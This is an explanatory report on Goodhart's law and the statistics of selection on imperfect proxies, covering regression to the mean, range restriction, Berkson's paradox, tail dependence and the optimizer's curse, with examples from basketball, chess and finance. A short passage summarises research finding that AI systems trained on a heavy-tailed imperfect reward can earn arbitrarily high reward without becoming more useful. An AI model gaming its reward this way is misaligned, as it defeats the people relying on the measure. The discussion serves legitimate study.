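# Why correlated proxies and true values diverge at the extremes

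## Proxies, true values and selection

People often choose by one measure while caring about another. A university admits students on exam scores and hopes for good scholars; a donor ranks charities by their estimated benefit and hopes for actual benefit. The measure they can see is a proxy, and what they want is the true value. A decent proxy agrees well with the true value across ordinary cases but much less among the most extreme ones. The case with the highest proxy score seldom has the highest true value, and its true value usually falls short of what the proxy suggested, by an amount that tends to grow as selection becomes stricter. Statisticians know parts of this pattern as regression to the mean and the winner's curse. Economists know a related pattern as Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target. AI researchers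 encounter the problem when they train a system to score well on an imperfect measure of what they want.

Height clearly helps in basketball. The average player in the NBA, the North American professional league, was 6'7" at the start of the 2024–25 season, compared with 5'9" for the average man in the United States, according to Sports Illustrated's *What's the Average Height of an NBA Player in 2025?*. The tallest player in 2025–26, Victor Wembanyama at 7'4", was a finalist for the league's Most Valuable Player award, as Sports Illustrated's *Tallest NBA Players of 2025–26 (and All Time)* reports. But the winner was Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, who is not among the league's ten tallest players and received 83 first-place votes, according to Basketball Reference's *2025-26 NBA Awards Voting*. Of the next two tallest players after Wembanyama, both 7'3", Zach Edey played only 11 games because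 of injuries, and Rocco Zikarsky spent most of the year with a team in the NBA's development league.

Even if every extra inch of height helped, the tallest basketball player would usually not be the best, because ability depends on other things too. Height may also stop helping beyond some point, perhaps because very tall players lose agility. In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis (2014) granted that trade-offs like this are probably common, but doubted that they could explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere. For example, the tennis players with the fastest serves on record are usually not the best players, and the smartest parents usually don't have the smartest children.

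### The vocabulary

Write U for the proxy, V for the true value and X for the error, the difference between them:

U = V + X

The equation is true by definition because X is defined as U − V, but claims about how much X varies, whether it is related to V, and how often it is very large can be false. Most disagreements about proxies are about these properties of X.

The equation needs U and V in the same units, but basketball ability isn't measured in inches. We can instead express both height and ability as the number of standard deviations above or below average. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the average, and it measures how far cases typically lie from the average. For the height of American men it is about three inches, so the average NBA player is a little over three standard deviations taller than the average man. X is then the amount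 by which a player's height overstates his ability. It is large and positive for a very tall player with little ability, and negative for a six-foot player who is very good.

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight line. At 1 every case lies exactly on a rising line, at 0 there is no straight-line tendency, and at −1 every case lies exactly on a falling line. Correlation summarises all the cases, most of which sit near the middle, so a high correlation gives rather little information about the few at the far end, which are the ones a selector cares about.

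The normal distribution is the bell curve. It arises when many small independent influences add up, and adult height follows it fairly well. On a normal curve, about one case in 6 lies more than one standard deviation above the average, one in 44 more than two, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. Each further standard deviation makes cases rarer by a larger factor. Cases beyond four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than cases beyond two, and cases beyond eight are tens of billions of times rarer than cases beyond four.

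Other distributions thin out far more slowly. In a typical heavy-tailed one, each doubling of the value might make it four times rarer, however large the value already is. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Personal wealth is a standard example of a heavy tail, since many people have ten thousand times the average wealth, whereas nobody is ten times the average height. Whether the error X has a light or a heavy tail matters a great deal once selection becomes severe.

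### Two ways of selecting

Selection starts from a reference distribution, the distribution of cases before anyone has chosen among them. One way to select is to draw n candidates from it and take the one with the highest proxy value U, as an employer does when interviewing a hundred applicants for one post. The other is to keep a top fraction, as a school does when it admits the best-scoring one per cent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, formalise selection in this second way, as a proxy threshold that every permitted case must reach.

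Picking the best of n candidates and picking a top fraction give similar results when n matches the fraction. If the proxy is normally distributed, the best of 100 candidates scores on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one per cent average 2.7. Selection pressure means how extreme the chosen cases are, and it rises slowly as n grows or the fraction shrinks. In the normal case, increasing n from 100 to 1,000 raises the best candidate's expected score only from 2.5 to about 3.2.

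Both forms of selection choose among existing cases without changing them. A scout who picks tall players, for example, does not make anyone taller. Changing the proxy directly, or paying people to raise it, creates more ways for the proxy to fail as a guide to the true value.

### Four questions that get run together

"Does the proxy still work at the extremes?" can mean at least four things.

- Does the same case come top on both U and V?
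- How far does the true value of the chosen cases fall short of their proxy scores?
- How strongly do U and V correlate among the chosen cases alone?
- Does selecting harder on U still raise V?

These questions have different answers even in a simple model. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.75. The proxy U = V + X then correlates with V at 0.8, which would make it an excellent proxy in most fields.

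| Cases kept | Average U | Average V | Shortfall | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% by U | 2.19 | 1.40 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 3.33 | 2.13 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.21 | 2.69 | 1.52 | 0.33 |

The column for V shows that it is right to keep selecting, although the last column alone would suggest that the proxy was becoming less useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the limit for normal variables. As the threshold on U rises, the correlation among the selected cases goes to zero, but their expected V grows without bound as long as V varies more than X. They call this outcome benign. The shortfall also keeps growing, which matters to someone who must budget based on the result, but much less to someone who only wants the best available pick.

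The question about winners is different because it concerns only ranks, not how much candidates differ in value. We may lose almost no value by missing the best of ten thousand candidates if the one we choose is nearly as good. In Lewis's model, the tallest basketball player is unlikely to be the best, but a player of 6'11" is still a better bet than one of 6'4".

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on 34,839 adults who performed at international level in sport, science, music and chess. Here early performance is the proxy and peak adult performance is the true value. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not done so as juniors. Nearly nine in ten of those who reached international level at either age therefore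 reached it at only one. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten differ to about the same degree. These figures describe overlap among top performers, which is easily confused with how well early performance predicts later performance. The overlap can be weak even when early performance is a useful predictor. The review also cites studies of over a million young and sub-elite participants in which higher early performance generally went with better later performance.

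Güllich and colleagues also report that across the highest adult levels, peak performance correlates negatively with early performance. This correlation is much harder to interpret because it is measured only among people selected for high performance. In a reply included in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), the researcher Michel Nivard argued that the negative slope is "the mechanical consequence of selection". He argued that early and adult performance go together in the population, but looking only at the elite reverses the relation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, uses simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's relation to performance among world-class adults.

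Selection can reverse the correlation between a proxy and the true value, but it doesn't always. In the normal model, a cut-off on one of the two measures weakens their correlation but never makes it negative. For selection alone to reverse the correlation, the filter has to depend on both measures. For example, a college that admits students on the sum of two test scores may find that those with high marks on one test tend to have lower marks on the other. Whether entry to the elite works this way in chess or athletics is an empirical question, and the possibility of a selection effect does not settle it.

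The simpler effect, a shrinking correlation, is called range restriction. Keeping only high scorers removes most of the variation in U but leaves the variation in V that comes from other causes, so U accounts for less of the remaining variation in V. Kell and Wai (2019) point out in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that the correlation between height and performance among professional basketball players is trivial and sometimes even negative. One of the studies they cite for this, *Importance of team height to winning games in the National Basketball Association* (2018), covered ten seasons and found that team height did not predict regular-season wins after adjustment for offensive and defensive ratings, among other things. That adjustment would hide much of height's effect, since height presumably helps teams win by improving those ratings. The weak correlation among professionals doesn't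 show that height is useless to scouts.

Kell and Wai make the same objection to the popular claim that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. They compared 100 US senators with 441 members of the House of Representatives, a less prestigious office, and found that senators were twice as likely to have attended a university whose average test scores were in roughly the top one per cent of ability. Attendance is a crude measure of ability, and money or connections could produce the same pattern, but the result is what one would expect if intelligence still mattered among people who had already succeeded.

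The table shows that selecting harder still raises true value, but this result depends on the normal curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a related result for AI systems trained on an imperfect reward with a penalty for straying from the original model. Loosening the penalty lets true value rise without limit if the error is light-tailed, but if it is heavy-tailed, some systems can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

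### Where the idea comes from

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he stated what is now called Goodhart's law. As Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, the Bank had found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates, and used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Similar ones failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the measure of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator almost always failed worst. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote", saying that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a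 target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, through Keith Hoskin and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart largely attributed the breakdown to a change in banks' behaviour. Under the new rules, they competed for deposits by offering higher interest rates, and the money figures rose. Lewis's 2014 essay, which does not mention Goodhart, describes a divergence that happens even when nobody changes behaviour, as when a scout ranks players by height.

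*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) covers both ideas in a list of four ways a proxy can fail. The table shows the regressional effect, in which selecting on a proxy also selects for its error, so the true value falls short of what the proxy suggests. Garrabrant considers this effect the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. The extremal effect occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and true value differs from the one observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk, which data on ordinary tall men would not have predicted. The causal effect occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the true value, as when a person takes up basketball in order to grow. The adversarial effect occurs when other people know the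 proxy and arrange to score well on it for their own reasons, as when an aspiring player lies about his height.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional effect does not feel like something the original law was about. That seems historically right, and Garrabrant himself names the adversarial effect as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark. From here on, this report nevertheless covers the regressional and extremal effects, which require only a proxy, a true value and a choice. The causal and adversarial effects also require someone to interfere with the cases, so they call for a study of incentives and interventions.

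## Why the top scorer on one measure is rarely the top scorer on another

Lewis's 2014 essay starts with a scatter plot of cases, with the proxy U on the horizontal axis and the true value V on the vertical axis. If U and V are normal and correlated, the dots fill a tilted ellipse, which is thin when the correlation is strong and nearly round when it is weak. The ellipse's rightmost point, where U is greatest, is somewhat below and to the right of its highest point, where V is greatest. So the case with the highest U is usually not the one with the highest V.

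When U and V are jointly normal and measured in standard deviations from their means, the positions of these points depend only on the correlation r and how far out the line of equal density lies. If the line reaches as far as U = c, its rightmost point is at (c, rc) and its highest point is at (rc, c). With r = 0.8 and c = 3, these are (3, 2.4) and (2.4, 3). The two points coincide only when r = 1.

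As Lewis notes, some dots always fall outside the ellipse, so it is not a boundary. The sample also has to be large enough to fill in the bulges on either side of the missing corner, and the tighter the correlation, the larger the sample must be. In a small sample, the same case often scores highest on both measures.

### Counting heads

The ellipse describes the pattern, but Lewis explains it by counting people. Suppose wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally, are independent and are normally distributed. Intelligence, the proxy, then has a correlation of 0.71 with wealth, the true value. In this toy model, very high intelligence does not reduce wealth.

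If intelligence is normally distributed, a population with ten people at +4 standard deviations has about 316,000 people in all. Conscientiousness among these ten is distributed as it is in the general population, so the most conscientious of them will be at about +1.5, for a total of 5.5. There are about 420 people at +3 (Lewis says around 500), and the most conscientious of them will be at about +3, for a total of 6. The richest person at +3 is therefore usually richer than the richest person at +4. The richest person in the whole population will on average be about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, and about 170 people will be more intelligent.

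Any one person at +4 is still more likely to have the top score on the second trait than any one person at +3. The top scorer comes from the +3 group because it has forty times as many people who might happen to score very high on that trait. Lewis guessed that Bill Gates, then the richest man in America, might be at about +4 for intelligence. If so, about ten thousand Americans would be at least as intelligent.

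Lewis contrasts this with the trade-off explanation, which he calls "too much of a good thing". Both explanations predict that the top scorers will differ. But if extreme intelligence did harm, the average wealth of people at +4 could fall below the average at +3, whereas in the toy model the average keeps rising at the same rate. To test for a trade-off, we should therefore look at the average V at each level of U, because we'd expect the top scorers to differ even without one.

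### The angle between two measures

Lewis also gives a geometric version, in which the N cases' deviations from the average U form an arrow in N-dimensional space, and their deviations from the average V form another. The cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. This is also the formula for the correlation, so r = cos θ.

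The cosine of the angle between the factor and the outcome is their correlation, r, not R-squared as Lewis wrote. In his example the angle is 60 degrees, and a case at +4 on the factor has an expected outcome of +2. Those figures are right for r = 0.5, where the factor accounts for a quarter of the variance in the outcome. If R-squared were 0.5, as he has it, the angle would be 45 degrees and the expected outcome +2.8. His broader point still holds. The expected outcome is r times the factor, so the gap between the two grows in proportion to the factor.

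The same angle gives the chance that one case wins on both measures when there are only two cases. Subtract one case's scores from the other's. The differences in U and V are again normal with correlation r, and there is a shared winner if they have the same sign. In coordinates where every direction is equally likely, the signs differ in two wedges of angle θ out of a full turn. The chance of different winners is therefore θ/π, with θ in radians, and the chance of a shared winner is

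P = 1 − θ/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 1/2 when r = 0, two in three when r = 0.5, and about four in five when r = 0.8.

### The chance of a shared winner

No simple formula exists for larger samples, but the probability is easy to simulate. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the pseudonymous researcher Gwern found how strongly two measures must correlate for there to be a 50% chance that the same candidate comes top on both. The required correlation is about 0.43 with three candidates, 0.78 with ten, 0.91 with a hundred, and 0.92 with 193, the largest number simulated. Gwern gives the correlation between two sittings of the SAT, the American university admissions test, as about 0.95. Most proxies correlate much less strongly with what they stand in for than two sittings of the same test do with each other.

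*Dynamic Bivariate Normal Copula* (2015) shows that, as the sample size n grows, the highest scores on two measures stay dependent only if the correlation r between the measures approaches 1, with 1 − r shrinking in proportion to 1/ln n. This is why the required correlation rises slowly in large samples. Extending Gwern's series on that basis gives a required correlation of about 0.975 for a million candidates.

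If r stays fixed, the chance of a shared winner falls towards zero, and a short derivation shows how fast. Among n candidates, the highest U is near √(2 ln n). *Conditional Limits of W_p scale Mixture Distributions* (2008) includes the result that the same candidate's V is then centred on r√(2 ln n), with a standard deviation of √(1−r²). To win on V as well, the candidate has to reach the highest V, which is also near √(2 ln n). It must therefore beat its own average by (1−r)√(2 ln n). Divided by its standard deviation, that is

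z = √((1−r)/(1+r)) × √(2 ln n)

The chance that a normal variable exceeds a large z shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), so

P ≈ n^(−(1−r)/(1+r))

The probability of being extreme on both measures gives the same exponent. De Carvalho and Ramos review a measure of association in the extremes that equals r for normal variables in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (2012). It implies that if a small fraction p of cases passes some level on each measure, a fraction of about p^(2/(1+r)) passes it on both. With n candidates and p = 1/n, the expected number in the top 1/n on both measures is therefore about n^(−(1−r)/(1+r)). Ledford and Tawn derived the limiting chance of a shared winner for many kinds of dependence in *Concomitant tail behaviour for extremes* (1998).

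Both routes leave out factors that change more slowly than any power of n. For normal variables, the missing factor is a power of ln n, which lowers the chance somewhat further.

| Correlation r | Chance of a shared winner falls roughly as | A thousand times more candidates divide it by roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^−1 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | n^−0.60 | 63 |
| 0.5 | n^−0.33 | 10 |
| 0.8 | n^−0.11 | 2.2 |
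| 0.95 | n^−0.03 | 1.2 |

As the number of candidates, n, grows, the chance that the same candidate has the highest U and the highest V falls towards zero. It falls more slowly than 1/n, which is the chance when U and V are unrelated. Gwern, like many others, writes that the chance approaches 1/n, but this doesn't follow from the theorem behind it. The theorem is that in very large samples, the size of the highest U carries almost no information about the size of the highest V, which implies only that the chance of a shared winner approaches zero. In Gwern's own simulations for r = 0.25, the chance rises relative to 1/n as the sample grows. It is 0.58 with two candidates (1.2 times 1/n), 0.18 with ten (1.8 times) and 0.11 with twenty (2.2 times).

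With r = 0.8 and a million candidates, the top scorer on U is at about +4.9. Its V averages +3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and must reach about +4.9 to be the highest. That is 1.6 standard deviations above its average, which has a chance of about one in twenty. Allowing for sampling variation in both maxima brings the chance closer to one in ten, compared with one in a million if U and V were independent. At r = 0.95 the same rough calculation gives better than one in five, so Gwern goes too far in calling a shared winner among a million "near-impossible" at that correlation.

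The top scorer on U usually ranks high on V even when it isn't first. In the example with r = 0.8, typically only about 50 of the million candidates have a higher V.

Gwern draws two practical lessons. First, even measures correlated at 0.9999 will have different top scorers in a large enough sample, so the fact that the best on A is not the best on B doesn't show that A doesn't matter to B. Second, selectors who insist on a candidate who is top on several measures at once may reject the best all-rounder, who is seldom top on any one of them.

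### What a narrow slice does to a correlation

How far range restriction weakens a correlation depends on how much variation in U is left. Suppose V is r times U plus independent noise, and selection on U shrinks the standard deviation of U to a fraction s of what it was. The noise stays the same, and the correlation among the selected cases becomes

r′ = rs / √(1 − r² + r²s²)

Some of Lewis's readers correctly pointed out that the correlation weakens in any narrow slice, not only in the tails. With r = 0.8, the correlation is 0.48 among the top 10% by U, but only about 0.10 among the middle 10%, from the 45th to the 55th percentile. The correlation is higher in the top slice because its long tail spreads out the U values, giving them a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.07 in the middle. In both slices, each extra unit of U adds 0.8 units of V on average. The tail is special only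 because so few people are in it, which is the point of Lewis's head count.

Selecting on both measures can reverse the correlation between them, as when a college admits students on the sum of two test scores. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The data scientist Downey gives an example in *Berkson Goes to College*. Across all test-takers, verbal and maths scores correlate at about 0.7, so someone with 600 on the verbal test gets about 570 in maths on average. At an imaginary elite university where the average is 700 on both tests, a student with 750 on the verbal test is probably below the university's average in maths.

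Suppose a university admits students by the total of their maths and verbal scores, and the two scores are jointly normal with equal spread. The sum and difference of the scores are then independent, so admitting by total reduces the variation in the sum but not in the difference. Once the sum varies less than the difference, the scores are negatively correlated among admitted students, even though being good at one subject doesn't make anyone worse at the other. If the scores correlate at 0.7 overall, the correlation is about −0.02 among the top 10% by total and about −0.29 among the top 1%.

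### Young stars and adult champions

The review of elite performers by Güllich and colleagues shows how easily these effects get mixed up. Its figure of nearly nine in ten different people is based on the share of people in at least one group who are in both. For international athletes, that share is about one eighth.

An overlap of this size is compatible with a strong relationship. If international level means roughly the best 0.7% at each age, a normal model with a correlation of about two-thirds between junior and senior performance would produce this overlap. Güllich and colleagues report that, in seven samples with 1.8 million athletes, those who reached international junior championships had about 49 times the odds of reaching senior ones that other athletes had. Most senior internationals still come from outside the junior elite, because more than 99% of young athletes are outside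 it.

Some of the review's other overlaps are harder to interpret because the groups differ in size. Of the people who were in either the top 1% on childhood cognitive tests or the top 5% of later earners, 99% were in only one of the two groups. That figure would be 80% even if every one of those children had become a top earner, so 99% is less striking than it looks.

Güllich and colleagues conclude that early top performance is "not a sensible selection criterion" for training programmes, which seems too strong. A coach with ten places and no other information would do well to fill them with top juniors, because they are much more likely than other young athletes to succeed later. But a federation that admitted only top juniors would lose most of its future internationals. The evidence supports keeping a route open for late developers, but it doesn't show that early results are a bad guide.

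The evidence is weaker for the review's claim that, among the very best, those with higher peak performance tend to have performed worse early on. In chess, 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three had a peak rating 48 points higher than nine players who had ranked fourth to tenth, but their rating at age 14 had been 62 points lower. A player rated 62 points above an opponent is expected to score about 59% against them. A difference this modest between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

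The review anticipates the criticism that the pattern is a statistical artefact, and argues that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean could produce a negative association. That is right, but Berkson's paradox can. Shortly after the review appeared, *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked whether the pattern came from conditioning on a collider, a variable that two others both influence. The post noted that short players seem to do well in today's NBA, presumably because a short player has to be exceptionally good at everything else to get in. A more specific objection, in a comment on the literary blog The Common Reader, is that selection into the elite samples depended on both early and adult performance.

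The chess players were selected on adult rankings alone, which can't by itself reverse a positive correlation in the normal model. Some other filter would have to be involved, and dropping out is a plausible one. A 14-year-old with middling results may stay in competitive chess only if there are other signs of promise, whereas a star will stay anyway. The comparison between Nobel laureates and unsuccessful nominees is more vulnerable to selection effects. If nomination rewards a long record as well as a peak, a nominee with a lower peak would need a stronger early career. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* also found that such patterns depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

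A fair test would be to follow everyone who starts, including those who quit, and check whether better early performers reach higher peaks on average. The low overlap is already well established, but the negative relationship remains uncertain until someone does this across several fields.

### When the extremes do coincide

The results so far on falling chances assumed normal variables. Under other kinds of dependence, the same case can keep ranking first on both measures, however large the sample. Whether it does depends on the tail-dependence coefficient λ, which is the limit, as p shrinks to zero, of the share of cases in the top fraction p on U that are also in the top fraction p on V.

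λ depends only on ranks, so it is a property of the copula, which describes how ranks on two measures are related, regardless of each measure's own distribution. Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that λ = 0 for normal variables whenever r is below 1, as de Carvalho and Ramos recount. Even at r = 0.99, a case far enough out on U is almost never equally extreme on V.

The Student-t distribution behaves differently. To make a Student-t pair, draw two correlated normal variables and divide both by the same random number. Occasionally the divisor is close to zero, and then both values become enormous together. The shared divisor gives the pair a positive coefficient:

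λ = 2T(−√((ν+1)(1−r)/(1+r)))

Here ν is the number of degrees of freedom, with smaller values giving heavier tails, and T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.5 and ν = 4, λ is about 0.25. With r = 0 it is still about 0.08, so two uncorrelated measures can reach extremes together.

Falling markets are the usual example of extremes that occur together. The daily losses on shares in two different industries may be only weakly related on ordinary days, but in a crash nearly everything falls at once because the same cause affects both. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, a normal model gives about a 5% chance that the second share has a one-in-a-thousand loss on a day when the first does. The Student-t model with four degrees of freedom gives more than 25%. An investor who relied on the normal model would badly underestimate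 the risk of large losses on both at once. Khorrami Chokami and Kratz (2023), in *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants*, cite the global financial crisis, the pandemic and the rise in cyber attacks as events with strongly dependent extremes, and consider the assumption of independent extremes too restrictive for most practical purposes.

When λ is positive, the chance of a shared winner levels off above zero as the number of cases grows. *Probabilities of concurrent extremes* (2015) studies this chance for weather stations, where a shared winner is a day on which several stations record their maximum. It proves that for a broad class of models of extremes, the limiting chance for two stations equals Kendall's tau, which is the probability that two random cases come in the same order on both measures minus the probability that they come in opposite orders.

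Heavy tails can also make the same candidate come top on both measures, by widening the gap between first and second place. If the true value is normally distributed, the best of 100 candidates is on average about 0.36 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, and the best of a million only about 0.2. As the sample grows, the leaders get closer together while the proxy's error stays the same size, so the error reorders them more easily. If the true value has a tail in which each doubling is four times rarer, the best is on average twice the runner-up at any sample size. A modest, light-tailed error can't close a gap that large. A heavy-tailed error has the opposite effect, because the largest error can decide who comes top on the proxy.

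It is hard to tell from data whether λ is zero. De Carvalho and Ramos write that real data often show λ = 0, but also that dependence can persist to quite high levels before it disappears. In a sample of 5,000 cases, five are in the top 0.1% on U. With r = 0.5, the expected number of those five that are also in the top 0.1% on V is 0.3 under the normal model and about 1.3 under the Student-t model with four degrees of freedom. Finding one such case, or none, would therefore do little to show which model is right.

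## How far the true value falls behind when the error is ordinary noise

How much a selector loses by missing the best candidate depends on the error X. The simplest case is ordinary noise, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Luck in an exam is roughly this kind of error.

### Why high scores are partly luck

Let V have variance a and X have variance b, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If a candidate has a proxy score of u, then a true value of v requires an error of u − v. The likelihood of that combination is proportional to

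e^(−v²/(2a) − (u−v)²/(2b))

This is greatest where v/a = (u − v)/b. The distribution of V given the score is also normal, so its peak is its average, and solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u × a/(a + b)

On average, true value and error contribute to a score in proportion to their variances. If the true value V has twice the variance of the error X, V accounts for an average of two thirds of any score, however high.

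The fraction a/(a + b) equals r², where r is the correlation between U and V. If the true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.75, r is 0.8 and the fraction is 0.64, so a candidate who scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.92.

If we measure U and V each in its own standard deviations, the formula becomes the one from Lewis's geometry, in which a case z standard deviations from the mean on the proxy has an expected true value rz standard deviations from the mean. The factor is r instead of r² because the proxy includes the error and so is more spread out than the true value. A donor who wants to know how much of a charity's estimated benefit to expect needs r². The version with r gives how exceptional the charity is likely to be, and it also works when U and V have no common unit, as with height and basketball ability.

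Francis Galton found this pattern, now called regression to the mean, in the nineteenth century when he compared the heights of parents and their adult children. Very tall parents have children who are tall on average, but not as tall as their parents. Very tall children also have parents who are, on average, less tall than they are, so the pattern doesn't mean that heights are converging. Likewise, if two sittings of the SAT correlate at 0.95, the figure Gwern gives, people who scored three standard deviations above average the first time will average about 2.85 the second time, even though they haven't got worse at the test.

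### The gap grows slowly

Among n candidates, the highest true value and the highest proxy score are on average equally far out, since each is the maximum of n normal variables. If that distance is z, selecting on V directly would gain z, and selecting on U gains rz. Selecting on U therefore achieves a share r of the possible gain for any n, but the absolute gap, (1 − r)z, grows with z. The table uses Gwern's values for z and a correlation of 0.9. Its last column gives the correlation between U and V among the top 1/n of cases.

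| Candidates (n) | Best proxy score | Its expected true value | Gap | Correlation among the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 5.80 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Since z is near √(2 ln n) in large samples, the gap grows roughly in proportion to √(ln n). Going from a hundred candidates to a hundred million only slightly more than doubles it. The same growth applies when developers generate many answers from a language model and keep the one that an automatic scorer rates highest.

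We can also express the loss as a smaller pool of candidates. With r = 0.9, the candidate who scores highest on the proxy out of ten billion is on average as good as the best of about 170 million chosen by a perfect measure. With r = 0.5, that candidate is only as good as the best of about 940.

Individual true values vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.44 when r = 0.9. The top scorer among a hundred therefore has about a 28% chance of a true value at least as far above average as its score, and the top scorer among ten billion has about a 7% chance.

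### A vanishing correlation and a rising true value

The last column of the table follows from the range-restriction formula. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how quickly this correlation goes to zero. If a selector keeps the top fraction α, it approaches

r / √((1 − r²)(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

The main term under the root is 2 ln(1/α), so the correlation falls extremely slowly as α shrinks. The formula is accurate only for very small fractions. With r = 0.9, it gives a correlation of 0.91 for the top 1%, higher than in the whole population. For the top 0.01%, it gives 0.56, while the exact value is 0.43. The range-restriction formula is better for any fraction people are likely to use.

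El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rough guide, that selection is safe while α stays above e^(−r²/(2(1−r²))), which is about 12% when r = 0.9. But the normal model doesn't change behaviour at 12%. The correlation is positive at every cut-off, and keeping a smaller fraction always raises the expected V.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. In the normal model, range restriction makes the correlation collapse, but the line that relates the average V to U, which a selector relies on, keeps the same slope. This gives some support to the objection in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* that the regressional effect is not really Goodhart's law.

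Real errors are often related to the true value. Teachers may mark more generously when they already think well of a student, for example. Majka and El-Mhamdi extended the normal model to this case by giving V and X a covariance c, which is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. As the threshold m on the proxy rises,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

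The outcome is still benign, since V keeps rising even as its correlation with U among the selected cases goes to zero. Their condition that V varies more than X is stricter than necessary. The result needs only a + c > 0, meaning that U and V are positively correlated before selection. This is always true when the errors are independent. Even if the noise is many times larger than the differences in V, harder selection keeps raising V, although slowly.

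Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that a positive covariance lowers the expected true value at a given proxy level, because error makes up more of each score. That is right for a fixed threshold, but a selector with a fixed number of places usually does better with a positive covariance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5625, as in the example with r = 0.8, raising c from 0 to 0.2 raises r to 0.86. The average true value of the top 1% by proxy then rises from 2.13 to 2.28, even though their average shortfall from their scores also rises, from 1.20 to 1.45.

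### The optimizer's curse

Picking the candidate with the highest estimate produces a shortfall on average, even when all the candidates are equally good. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their first example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and someone estimates each value with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option and expects its estimated value will on average be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

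The proof is short, and it requires neither normal errors nor errors of equal size. Let the chosen option have estimate U₁ and true value V₁, and let the option that is really best have estimate U₂ and true value V₂. Then

U₁ − V₁ ≥ U₁ − V₂ ≥ U₂ − V₂

The first step holds because V₂ is the highest true value, and the second because U₁ is the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for the best option is unbiased. The left-hand side, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

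The optimizer's curse weakens when the options have different true values. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. With −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these disappointment figures, which replace the 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper. Ben-Haim's notes still use the old numbers.

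The old figures seem to compare the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, when they should use the true value of the option chosen. If so, they still let us split the disappointment of 0.54 into two parts. The winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option by 0.22, and sometimes choosing a worse option loses the other 0.32.

Errors that all the estimates share cause less disappointment on average. In Smith and Winkler's example, the estimates for several ways to develop an oil field all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every option looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. When the errors are perfectly correlated and equal in size, the average disappointment is zero. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions increase it.

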